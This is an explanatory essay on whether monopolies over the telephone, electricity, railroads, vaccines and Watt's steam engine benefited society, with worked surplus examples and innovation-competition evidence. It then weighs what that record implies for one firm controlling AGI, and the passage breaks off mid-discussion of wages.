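# Did monopolies over transformative technologies benefit society, and would a monopoly over AGI?

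## What counts as a monopoly and as a net benefit

A monopoly is a market in which one firm can set the price and terms on which everyone else gets a product. Firms in roughly that position supplied several technologies that changed daily life in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In the United States, the Bell companies ran most of the telephone system, electric utilities held exclusive territories, often only one railroad served a town, and drug companies sold many vaccines under patent. Each technology brought large benefits. Several companies are now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. It makes sense to look to the older monopolies for a hint of what would happen if one company controlled AGI.

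The historical question is whether monopoly control of telephones, power, railroads and vaccines left society better off. The forecasting question is whether the conditions that made those cases turn out well or badly would also be present with AGI. These questions are easy to confuse, but a person can answer them differently. Someone who thinks the Bell monopoly was good for the United States might still fear an AGI monopoly, perhaps because regulators could hold down the price of a phone call but might be unable to control the owner of an AGI. It is also consistent to think the railroads abused their position and to prefer one careful AGI developer to several in a race.

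Most of today's argument about AI concerns a few firms, not one. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time): OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI as a possible fourth. Their definition of market power requires only that one firm or a small handful control the whole market, so it covers this case. But it doesn't distinguish a few firms that undercut one another, which can leave buyers nearly as well off as a crowded market would, from a few that match one another's prices, which can charge almost as much as a single seller would.

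### Where the control comes from

A firm can come to control a technology in four main ways. It may hold a patent, which bars others from using its invention for a fixed number of years. It may be in a business that one firm can run more cheaply than two, which economists call a natural monopoly. A government may grant it a franchise, an exclusive right to serve some territory, usually in return for public control of its prices and a duty to serve. The result is a regulated monopoly. Or the firm may buy its rivals or shut them out, for instance by selling below cost until they fail. The OpenStax textbook's *Key Concepts and Summary* also lists control of a physical resource, which matters less in the cases here.

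American courts treat monopoly power as unlawful only when anticompetitive conduct goes with it, a rule quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly*. Antitrust law can therefore be used against a firm that excluded its rivals, but it can do little about a high price charged by a firm that runs the only network worth building in its area. This limit is the usual reason for price regulation.

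Natural monopoly has an exact definition. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which a firm can produce a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however the output the market wants divides into Q1 and Q2,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the simplest case, in which a firm pays a fixed cost F to start and then a constant cost c for each unit, so that C = F + cq. Two firms would pay F twice, so one firm can produce the same output at lower cost. Average cost falls as output grows because F is spread over more units, but marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) stays at c. McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, describes natural monopolies as industries whose marginal cost keeps falling, but Joskow rejects that definition outright, and the simple case is a counterexample to it.

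The condition depends on the size of the market as well as on the technology. In another of Joskow's examples, a firm's costs are 1 + q², where q is its output. One firm can then supply the market more cheaply than two until total output reaches about 1.4 units. Above that, two firms are cheaper, so a natural monopoly can cease to be one as its market grows. Low cost alone also doesn't give a firm the power to overcharge, because a rival that could enter, undercut it and leave without losing its investment would keep the price down. Joskow concludes that the case for regulation needs both economies of scale and large costs that a firm cannot recover, such as the cost of track or buried cable.

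Railroads led economists to the idea of natural monopoly. Classical economists had expected that a monopoly without legal protection would not last, since high prices would attract competitors. According to McNish, American and British governments chartered duplicate railroad lines and encouraged them to compete, but the price wars that followed ended in a merger, a cartel, or bankruptcy for all but one line. By 1894 the economist Richard Ely was listing railways, telegraphs, telephones and gasworks as monopolies by their own nature.

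In practice, the four sources of control overlap, and an industry can shift from one to another. The table gives a rough guide for the United States.

| Technology | Main kind of control | Approximate dates |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Patents, then a period of open competition, then acquisitions and a regulated near-monopoly | Patents 1876–1894; near-monopoly 1910s–1984 |
| Electricity | Local franchises under state regulation, defended as natural monopolies | 1900s–1990s; local wires to the present |
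| Railroads | Natural monopoly on many local routes, strengthened by mergers and cartels | 1850s–1920s, when trucks began to compete |
| Vaccines | Patents on particular products, often with few makers | Mostly since the 1980s; about 20 years from each filing |

The source of a monopoly's control matters because it affects which alternative the monopoly should be compared with. If the control came from a patent, it is unclear whether anyone would have made the invention without one. The alternative to a natural monopoly may be two sets of wires down the same street, or a public utility. If a firm bought its competitors, the alternative is a market in which they stayed independent.

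### Benefit compared with what?

Net social benefit means all the gains to buyers, sellers and third parties, minus all the costs. It is defined only relative to a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Three counterfactuals are common: no technology at all, the same technology under competition, and the same technology under public provision. The net benefit of a monopoly can differ widely depending on which one is used.

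Suppose an invention costs 1,000 to develop and each unit costs 20 to make. Demand is P = 100 − Q, so nobody buys at a price of 100, and each price cut of 1 sells one more unit. Before development costs, a monopolist earns (P − 20)Q = (80 − Q)Q, which is largest at Q = 40, where the price is 60. Buyers gain ½ × 40 × 40 = 800 in consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay. The firm makes 40 × 40 = 1,600, or 600 after development costs. Society is therefore 800 + 600 = 1,400 better off than it would be without the technology.

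But buyers value another 40 units at more than the 20 each costs to make, and nobody makes them at a price of 60. The lost value, ½ × 40 × 40 = 800, is the deadweight loss. If a government had paid the 1,000 and sold the product at its marginal cost of 20, buyers would have taken 80 units and gained 3,200, for a net gain of 2,200 after subtracting the public's 1,000. Whether the monopoly was beneficial therefore depends on what it is compared with, since society is 1,400 better off than with no technology but 800 worse off than with public funding and a price of 20.

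If a regulator had ordered the monopolist to charge 20, the firm would have covered its production costs but recovered none of the 1,000 fixed cost. A firm that foresaw this would never develop the invention, so the low price works only if someone else pays the fixed cost. The economist Harold Hotelling proposed this for railways and utilities in 1938, with taxes covering the fixed cost, and Frischmann and Hogendorn (2015), in *Retrospectives*, recount the twelve-year argument that followed. One difficulty is that taxes also do harm. Joskow concentrates on a more modest alternative, the lowest price at which the firm breaks even. In this example that price is about 35.50, and society gains about 2,080, which is only 120 less than at a price of 20. If raising 1,000 in taxes does more than 120 of harm elsewhere in the economy, the break-even price is the better policy.

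The result under competition depends on whether rivals must also spend the 1,000. If they can copy the invention for nothing, as they often can with a chemical formula, the price falls to 20 and the inventor loses everything it spent, so it would not have invented anything unless it had some other reason to. If each firm has to spend its own 1,000, as a second railroad has to lay its own track, two firms that each choose their output taking the other's as given will sell a total of about 53 units at a price of about 47. Each then loses 289, and society gains 844, which is less than it gains under the monopoly. This is an example of the cost condition, and one of the two firms will presumably give up.

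A patent is a compromise that allows a monopoly for a limited time and competition afterwards. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, describe the trade-off as the value of the new inventions that patents encourage, minus the deadweight loss while the patents last and the cost of the research. If the gains and losses in the example are spread evenly over the invention's useful life of 20 years, ignoring interest, the monopoly earns 80 a year, so a patent of twelve and a half years exactly repays the research cost of 1,000. Competitors then push the price down to 20. The total deadweight loss is 500, instead of 800 under a 20-year monopoly, and society gains 1,700.

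| Arrangement | Price | Gain to buyers | Profit or loss after the invention is paid for | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invention | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two firms, each paying 1,000 | 47 | 1,422 | −578 | 844 |
| Permanent monopoly | 60 | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Patent for 12½ of 20 years | 60, then 20 | 1,700 | 0 | 1,700 |
| Regulated break-even price | 35.50 | 2,080 | 0 | 2,080 |
| Public funding, price at marginal cost | 20 | 3,200 | −1,000 (paid by taxpayers) | 2,200 |

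Real cases are less tidy than this ranking. The bottom row assumes that the government recognised a good invention in advance and was willing to pay for it, and the row above it assumes that the regulator knew the firm's costs. The patent row assumes that the inventor needed twelve and a half years of protection, when eight might have been enough, or none if the inventor was driven by curiosity. Any defence of patent monopolies depends on how long a patent inventors need, which is largely unknown. Budish and his co-authors reviewed nearly half a century of attempts to measure how much extra research a longer patent brings about, and found "essentially no credible empirical evidence". If another inventor would have produced the same device two years later, the monopolist deserves credit for only two years of its benefits.

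### Costs outside the arithmetic

The example counts only effects on buyers, the seller and, in one row, taxpayers. A full account would also subtract harms to other people, such as smoke from a power station that reaches people who may buy none of its electricity, and add benefits to them, such as the protection one person's vaccination gives a neighbour.

The surplus calculation also leaves out politics. Because a monopoly is profitable, firms will spend money to get and keep one. Joskow's examples include currying political favour for a patent or franchise, and building spare capacity to deter entrants. In the example, firms competing for the monopoly could spend the entire 600 of profit this way, which would reduce society's gain from 1,400 to 800 while buyers still paid 60. McNish quotes an older warning from Peter Grosscup, a conservative federal judge, who said in 1905 that as ownership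 of industry passed into a few hands, most Americans would become "dependents upon others". Grosscup was worried about who would hold power in a republic, which no surplus calculation captures and a lower price would not have resolved.

A firm earning 1,600 from one technology also has a reason to slow down any invention that might replace it. This harm is unusually hard to see because lists of famous inventions don't include the ones a monopolist shelved.

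### What is missing from the list

In the mid-1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Labs, had a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. According to Communications of the ACM's *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation*, AT&T soon ordered the laboratory to stop all research on the tape. Its managers thought people would use the telephone less if calls could be recorded. They expected businessmen to worry that a recording could undo a written contract, and they believed that callers would not want a very large share of their calls preserved. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold* reports that Bell Labs tested a machine on its own callers for six months in 1934, and that AT&T waited another 17 years to offer the technology to customers. Hickman's work stayed hidden until the 1990s, when the historian Mark Clark found the laboratory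 notebook in the company archive. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* quotes Clark's judgement that AT&T also "actively discouraged" others from developing magnetic recording.

All three accounts rely on Clark's research, so they amount to one well-documented case. The loss was also partial, because a Danish inventor, Valdemar Poulsen, had shown a magnetic recorder in Paris in 1900, and tape reached the United States from Germany after the Second World War. But those foreign machines are a large part of how we know anything was lost. If AT&T had controlled recording everywhere, there would have been no German tape for comparison, and perhaps no reason for a historian to investigate the loss.

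Any argument that starts from the telephone, electricity, railroads and vaccines has a selection problem, because people know these technologies through their success. A list of them leaves out whatever their owners suppressed. It also leaves out monopolies that produced little, such as the exclusive privileges that governments gave to guilds and favoured manufacturers, which the classical economists attacked. Both omissions make monopoly look better than it is. A third omission makes it look worse. Budish and colleagues point out that some inventions were scientifically possible but never reached the market because the protection on offer was too short to make the work profitable. These missing inventions are no easier to measure, because they left no archival record either.

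## Two readings of the record: monopoly as the source of progress, or limits on monopoly as the source

People who study the record disagree about whether monopoly has funded more inventions than it has suppressed. Some credit monopoly profit, or the hope of it, with most of the progress in industries like railroads and telephones. Others credit the weakening of monopolies, which happened when a patent expired, a rival entered, or a law forced the owner to open its network. Both groups agree that a few firms controlled these technologies for a time and that the technologies later became cheap, but they disagree about what caused the progress.

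### The case for crediting monopoly

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that the most important competition comes from new products and methods, which threaten a firm's survival and not just its profit margin. He called this process creative destruction. He thought other economists were wrong to judge markets by whether prices were close to costs, with technology held fixed. An economy that wastes something at every moment may still be richer after fifty years if faster growth requires the waste.

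Schumpeter wrote that investing for the long term in such an economy is "like shooting at a target that is not only indistinct but moving". Firms therefore protect themselves with patents, secrecy and long contracts, which most economists accept. He argued that some practices economists condemn serve the same purpose, such as charging a high price early to pay off a plant quickly, or building spare capacity to keep rivals out. He compared these practices to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster. He thought a single seller's position was valuable more because it let the firm plan ahead than because it let the firm charge a high price.

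He also thought that a few very large profits draw money into ventures that mostly disappoint. He noted that in the boom of the 1920s, about half of American corporations lost money, made no profit, or made too little to justify the investment. The chance of failure changes the calculation for the invention that costs 1,000 to develop and earns a monopolist 1,600. If only half of such projects succeed, the expected return is 800, and no investor should try even with a permanent monopoly. A regulator who let each successful inventor recover exactly 1,000 would stop every project with a real chance of failure.

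Schumpeter's best example is aluminium. Between 1890 and 1929, the inflation-adjusted price charged by the Aluminum Company of America, the only American producer, fell to about 9 per cent of its starting level, while output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400. This is hard to reconcile with the view that monopolists restrict output and fail to improve. It doesn't show that the monopoly caused the fall in price, since there was no second American aluminium industry to compare it with, and the company's patent protection ended in 1909, halfway through the period. Schumpeter replied that critics merely assume many small firms would have done as well at research and at finding new uses for the metal. That is fair, but he had no evidence that small firms would have done worse.

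His defence of monopoly is narrower than its reputation suggests. He wrote that a firm can rarely exploit buyers for long "unless buttressed by public authority", and that outside public utilities a single seller can usually keep its position for decades only by not behaving like a monopolist. Telephone, electric and railroad companies often did have public authority behind them, so his argument applies less well to them than to aluminium. He also conceded that an economy run by cartels might "sabotage all progress", and said he was not making a case against regulation.

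He also doesn't fully answer the objection that monopolies shelve inventions. He argued that a firm will adopt any new method that raises the value of its future income, and that what looks like suppression is often a sensible wait for the next improvement. This argument holds for a cheaper way of making the same product. But if AT&T's managers were right that the answering machine would reduce telephone use, shelving it was the profitable choice.

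Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt put creative destruction into mathematical form in 1992, in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, and shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. In their model, firms pay for research in the hope of inventing a better version of a product. The winner earns a monopoly profit until somebody else invents a still better one. In simplified form, if π is the yearly profit, r the interest rate and p the yearly chance of being displaced, the invention is worth

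V = π / (r + p)

If a monopoly earns 10 a year, interest is 5 per cent and the chance of displacement is 15 per cent a year, the monopoly's value, V, is 10 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 50. A research project with an even chance of success is then worth starting if it costs less than 25. If imitators halve the yearly profit, V drops to 25 and the most worth spending on the project drops to 12.5. Research depends on the expected profit, even though everyone knows the profit is temporary.

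The formula also shows a tension in Schumpeter's position. If nobody could ever displace the winner, V would rise to 200, a much bigger prize, but progress would stop, because outsiders make all the inventions in the model. The model therefore supports a large reward for winning, but not protecting the winner from displacement. Goldstein and Salib cite the model when they argue that a little market power among AI companies may be worth tolerating, and their argument depends on outsiders still being able to catch up.

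### The case for crediting the limits

People who take the opposite view accept that inventors need some reward, but they argue that the public gains most from a technology when it is cheap and others can improve it, and that an owner with exclusive control delays both. In their view, the gains come when the patent expires or a competitor enters the market. A court or legislature can bring these gains sooner by ordering the owner to license its patents or connect rivals to its network, as the Bell decrees did in the United States.

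The economist Kenneth Arrow supplied the main theoretical argument in 1962. Suppose a monopolist already earns 60, and an invention would let its owner earn 100. The monopolist gains only 40, because it gives up the 60 it had, while an entrant with no existing business gains the full 100. If the research costs 70, only the entrant will pay for it. Economists call this the replacement effect, since the monopolist would be replacing its own profits. In their review of the debate, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021), Griffith and Van Reenen describe it as working directly against Schumpeter's incentive.

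Those numbers assume an invention so good that the old product no longer matters. With a modest improvement, a monopolist still has less to gain than an inventor in a competitive market, because it sells fewer units. Suppose someone finds a way to make the same product, with demand P = 100 − Q, for 10 a unit instead of 20. The monopolist raises its output from 40 to 45 and its profit, before development costs, from 1,600 to 2,025, a gain of 425. If many firms were selling at cost instead, buyers would already be taking 80 units, and an inventor could license the method to all the firms for just under 10 a unit and earn nearly 800.

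Arrow assumed, however, that nobody else could make the invention, so the monopolist would keep its existing profit even if it didn't invest. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery changed that assumption in 1982. Suppose an entrant would earn 45 with the invention, and the monopolist's profit would then fall from 60 to 25. The entrant will pay up to 45 for the invention. The monopolist will pay up to 75, the difference between the 100 it would earn with the invention and the 25 it would earn if the entrant got it. So a threatened monopolist can have more reason to invest than the newcomer. But only 40 of that 75 is the gain from using the invention. The other 35 is what the monopolist would pay to stop a rival from having it.

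Arrow's ranking can also reverse when the invention is a new product rather than a cheaper process. *Product Innovation Incentives* analyses a market in which the old product stays on sale beside the new one. A monopolist selling both can gain more from the new product than a firm that must compete against the old one, if the new product is of higher quality. Theory alone therefore can't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on whether anyone can threaten the monopolist and on the kind of invention.

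The most radical version of this position is that patents should be abolished. Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that inventors can usually profit from secrecy, a head start, or keeping their key staff, and that patents do more harm than good. Griffith and Van Reenen agree that these other protections matter, more in some industries than in others, but doubt that drug companies could flourish without patents. A drug is expensive to test and often cheap to copy, so a head start is worth little.

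### An inverted U

Early statistical studies mostly compared firms or industries at a single date. That makes it hard to tell whether size leads to invention, since a successful invention also makes a firm bigger. In the 1990s Griffith, Van Reenen and Richard Blundell followed British firms over time, and their results give some support to both readings. Industries that became more open to competition went on to produce more innovations, but within an industry, the firms with larger market shares innovated more.

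Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tried to fit both halves into one model. Each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. Suppose a firm that is ahead earns 100 and a firm that is behind earns nothing. What level firms earn depends on how hard they compete. Ignoring later rounds, the gains from inventing are:

| Competition between level firms | Each level firm earns | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up |
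|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (they collude) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fierce | 10 | 90 | 10 |

Fiercer competition gives level firms more reason to pull ahead, which is close to Arrow's point. It also gives a firm that is behind less reason to catch up, because catching up would only bring it into a price war, which is Schumpeter's point. The overall effect depends on how much time industries spend in each condition. When competition is weak, level firms are slow to innovate, so most industries are level and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead and the other stops trying to catch up, so most industries are lopsided and more competition slows innovation. Innovation therefore rises with competition up to a point and then falls.

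To test this, Aghion and colleagues studied 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how small the average profit margin was. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5 per cent, close to the middle of the sample. Because innovation can itself change margins, they also looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as the Thatcher-era privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve.

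Later results are mixed. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. Correa and colleagues, also studying American manufacturing industries, found that technology advanced faster where competition was stronger. Studies of France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa support the inverted U, and one of Spain found that competition helps innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", but that the relation is more often positive than negative. Griffith was one of the 2005 paper's five authors, though their review lists the contrary findings.

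In *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) went back to the original data. The 2005 paper had fitted a quadratic curve, which can't level off without eventually turning down. Gelman used a more flexible curve and still found a rise followed by a fall, with a probability above 99 per cent. But this result depends on the assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and he still worried about whether profit margins and patent counts measure competition and innovation at all.

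Advocates emphasize whichever part of the inverted-U curve supports their position. *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, focuses on fragmented markets and presents the curve as evidence that innovation rises with concentration up to a point. Griffith and Van Reenen focus on concentrated markets and say the curve is clearly no reason to be lax with powerful firms. They add that the most controversial mergers tend to occur in markets where competition is already weak, and that weakening it further would reduce innovation.

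The curve is less useful for judging the great historical monopolies than either camp suggests. The industries in the sample had average margins of roughly 13 per cent or less, while the monopolist in the worked example makes 600 on sales of 2,400, a margin of 25 per cent, which is well above that range. If a commission holds down a regulated monopoly's profit, the monopoly will look like a competitive firm on this measure even though it has no rivals.

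Two narrower findings favour Schumpeter. *Competition and the value of innovation* (2025) compared patents granted just before and just after rival firms announced a merger. Those granted just after were worth 2.8 per cent more, which suggests that weaker competition raises the reward for inventing, though not necessarily the amount of invention. Hyo Kang's study of prosecuted American cartels, reported by Griffith and Van Reenen, offers more direct evidence. Firms innovated more while the cartels were operating than after prosecutors broke them up, apparently because they had more money to spend on research.

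### James Watt's patent

The most argued-over case is James Watt's steam engine. The engines that drained British mines in the mid-eighteenth century cooled their cylinder with water at every stroke and then had to reheat it. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot, which cut fuel use by more than half. He patented the idea in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. He and his partner, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, typically charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal the engine saved.

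Boldrin and Levine open *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008) by arguing that this patent held back the industrial revolution. They write that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent lasted, and more than 4,000 a year in the following thirty years. Fuel efficiency changed little under the patent, then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. They also point to Jonathan Hornblower, who designed a two-cylinder engine in 1781 and whose work was hindered by Boulton and Watt's patent. Boulton and Watt's firm kept building engines profitably after 1800, which suggests to Boldrin and Levine that it could have managed with less protection.

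The horsepower figures are weak evidence, because a growing technology adds more horsepower in its later decades under almost any rules, and Britain had many more factories to power by 1830. Fuel efficiency is a better test, and the best records come from Cornwall, where coal was expensive and mine owners watched their engines closely. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, by the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari (2004), describes what happened there. From 1811, a monthly report published the design and performance of the county's engines so that engineers could copy whatever worked. Most of them avoided patents, and Richard Trevithick left his high-pressure pumping engine of 1812 unpatented. The average work done per bushel of coal had roughly tripled by about 1840.

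The dates only partly support crediting the limits. For about a decade after the patent expired, the Cornish engines got no better, and by some accounts they got worse, since Boulton and Watt's staff had left and nobody was supervising maintenance as carefully. The engines began to improve when the mine owners started sharing information. The end of the patent wasn't enough by itself, but it made the sharing useful because engineers could now act on what they read.

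George Selgin and John Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents*, dispute the claim of delay more directly. The great advance after Watt was high-pressure steam. An engine that released its steam into the air needed no condenser, so Watt's patent didn't cover it. They argue that the real obstacles were weak boilers and a reasonable fear of explosions, and that the patent may even have pushed inventors towards high pressure as a way to avoid infringing it. This is a good reply for locomotives, but it is less convincing for the Cornish pumping engines, which combined high pressure with a separate condenser. Before 1800, the builders of such engines would have needed a licence from Watt, who thought high-pressure steam was dangerous.

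Watt's engine might not have reached the market without the patent. His first backer ran out of money, and Boulton entered the partnership only after Parliament had extended the patent, which fits Schumpeter's argument. But even if the patent was needed to raise money in 1775, it could have ended well before 1800. It probably helped bring the first engines into use, and its last years probably slowed the improvement of pumping engines, though nobody can say by how much.

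Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's business school, concludes instead that control of the engine didn't bring control of the gains. Yarn prices collapsed, and by 1830 cotton goods made up about half the value of Britain's domestic exports. But spinning machines and water power were responsible for much of that change, and the patent had expired thirty years earlier. His example therefore provides little evidence about who gained while Boulton and Watt were still in control.

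### What evidence would count

The Watt case shows how easy it is to pick the wrong test. A fall in price after a patent expires fits both accounts, because supporters of patents also expect the product to get cheaper when protection ends. It is more useful to ask whether the technology improved faster during the monopoly or after it, and whether anyone else was close to the same invention. The best evidence comes from places that had the same technology at the same time under different rules.

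| Evidence | If monopoly profit drove progress | If limits on monopoly drove progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | Investors held back until they had a patent or franchise | Other inventors were close behind, or public money paid for the work |
| Speed of improvement and spread | Fastest while control was secure | Fastest after expiry, entry or a legal order |
| Use of the profits | Research and construction that smaller firms could not have financed | Dividends, lawsuits and keeping new products off the market |
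| Places with different rules | Protected monopolies reached more people or charged less | Places with rivals or public suppliers did at least as well |

Each industry allows a different test. For the telephone, the patent years can be compared with the years of open competition and the regulated near-monopoly. For railroads and electricity, places that granted exclusive territories can be compared with places that allowed rivals or built public systems. For vaccines, much depends on who paid for the early research, because work that taxpayers had already financed can't be credited to a patent.

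## Three views on whether the record applies to AGI

Suppose the historical cases turn out well, and telephones, electric power, railroads and vaccines all left the public much better off although a few firms controlled them. It would still be unclear what this means for AGI. The argument from the record goes like this:

1. One firm, or a few, often controlled past transformative technologies for a time.
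2. The public gained greatly all the same.
3. AGI is similar to those technologies in the ways that matter.
4. So the public will probably gain greatly from AGI, even if one or a few firms control it.

If the gain in the second premise is measured against having no such technology, the conclusion is only that a monopolised AGI would be better than no AGI. Several competing developers or a public project might be better still. Also, if regulators held down prices or patents expired, the public gained from monopolies that were limited, and the argument supports only an AGI monopoly with similar limits.

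Four cases are also a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes we know nothing except past results, gives the chance of another success after n successes in n trials as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Four good outcomes out of four give 5/6, which leaves a one in six chance that AGI turns out badly. Twenty out of twenty would still leave a one in 22 chance. The formula also assumes a fair sample, but a list of famous successes is biased toward good outcomes.

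No prominent writer seems to use this argument to defend an unrestrained AGI monopoly, but some defend weaker versions of it. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) argues that even dramatic advances in AI would not make comparisons with earlier eras useless, but he expects broad benefits only if governments guide the technology. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) holds that past disruptions eventually "became governable through new norms and institutions", and that concentrated production has often coexisted with wide use. This is close to the argument above, except that Makrehchi credits the institutions. Catalini's claim about the steam engine concerns who got the money, and Goldstein and Salib would tolerate only a little market power.

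The more serious reasons for concentrating AGI development have nothing to do with the historical record. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) lists several that might persuade the American government to restrict competition. He says competition erodes the profits that pay for investment, may push companies to neglect safety, and may spread money across many useful products when a government competing with China wants the single most capable model. He regards the resulting concentration as a danger.

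### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the fullest case that AGI would be similar to past technologies. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so a normal technology can still have enormous effects. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that will set its own course.

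Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about speed. Researchers first invent a method, and companies then build products with it. People and firms decide whether to adopt the products, and the gains spread through the economy only as organisations, habits and laws change. Each step takes time, so a sudden jump in AI's abilities doesn't transform the economy just as suddenly. They expect the full transformation to take decades. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they cite American air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the harm the delay does.

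They also report that almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. That figure is now old, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. But a count of users doesn't measure how much they have changed the way they work, which Narayanan and Kapoor think matters. The job market is a better test. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment is below 5 per cent, growth is average, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate.

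An owner whose product has to be adopted by hospitals, courts and government offices can't turn a technical lead into control of society overnight, so legislators have time to respond. This isn't a defence of monopoly. Slow adoption doesn't keep prices down, because a monopolist can overcharge for a product whether it takes five years or fifty to spread.

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026). They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want to keep existing institutions exactly as they are. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Many sceptics end their argument there, but Kapoor and his co-authors treat the delay as a reason to ask how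 regulators could test drugs faster without making them less safe. So they favour reforming institutions, and they also want more spending on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Kapoor and colleagues assume that highly capable models will remain widely available, in which case there will be no AGI monopoly. If they are wrong, slow adoption would be the public's only protection. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves, and that if it is wrong, it will probably be wrong as a whole. The 2026 article reports early tests in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

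### The people who lived through it

AI could be normal in this sense and still be bad for the people alive when it arrives, as the industrial revolution was in Britain. The News Minute's *Will AI destroy jobs?*, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, reports that the average person worked about 2,760 hours a year in the mid-eighteenth century, 3,115 by 1800, and 3,366 about thirty years later. Most people's incomes did not rise to match, and living standards fell for three generations. Economic historians still dispute the size of the fall, but few would call the period a smooth improvement.

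Good economists at the time failed to see that machinery could hurt workers. David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, though he changed his mind two years later. Power looms were then arriving, and according to Knowable Magazine, a single one could produce more cloth than 10 to 20 people weaving at home. The cotton industry had many competing mills, so monopoly can't explain what happened to the weavers. Competition made cloth cheaper without helping their wages.

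*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* extends the point to farming, writing and iron. Farming brought more food but also, according to the essay, some ten thousand years of worse health, while writing and iron served tax collectors and armies early on. The evidence for the wider list is thin, since much of it came from ChatGPT's answer to a question that invited it to find harm. The essay makes exceptions for vaccines, sanitation and refrigeration, which helped people directly, but suggests that technologies that change how people produce and organise tend to favour the powerful first. One reader replied that electricity and telephones also helped people as soon as they were connected.

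If that reader is right, three of the four usual examples of beneficial monopolies belong to the gentle group. A list of vaccines, telephones and electric light makes a new technology look safer than a list of farms, mills and armies does. AGI would change production far more than the telephone did, so it is closer to the mills. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to have the drawbacks of earlier technologies under capitalism, including inequality.

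### Gains only where something limits the owner

Acemoglu and Johnson, as Carvalho summarises them, conclude from the same history that new technology raises ordinary living standards when workers have some bargaining power and the technology makes them more useful instead of replacing them. The equivalent claim about monopolies is that the public gained from a private telephone company because officials controlled its rates, and from patented medicines because the patents ended. AGI could bring the same benefits, but only if governments first impose effective limits on its owners.

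Kishtainy takes roughly this position. He notes that corporations with little concern for the wider economy make most of the choices about AI's direction. He is hopeful because governments now have policy tools that did not exist in the early nineteenth century, though they would need the political will to use them. Carvalho's account of the industrial revolution also supports the conditional reading. He argues that industrialization avoided catastrophe partly because elites' fear of revolution led Western countries to introduce universal suffrage and welfare states.

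Oil gives a cleaner test, because it has brought many countries large sums that depended little on how productive their people were. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use this evidence in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. It put the money into a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

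This is encouraging for rich democracies, but it also suggests that the limits have to be in place before the money arrives. Railroads and electric utilities grew over decades, which gave legislators time to learn from their abuses, but an AGI owner might grow faster. A deeper problem is that the old limits worked partly because a railroad needed workers, paying customers and the legislature's permission to lay track. A statute copied from 1900 will have less force against a company that no longer needs most of these things.

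### Workers and citizens

People who expect AGI to break the pattern usually start with wages. A telephone company that overcharged its customers still had to pay operators and linemen, and many of its customers used the telephone to do their own jobs better. Suppose a company sells $100 worth of services, pays $60 in wages and keeps $40. If an AI system can do the work for $10, the owner keeps $90 at the same price and the workers lose their $60. Competition between AI suppliers would push the price down towards $10, so buyers would get most of the gain, but the workers would still have less to spend.

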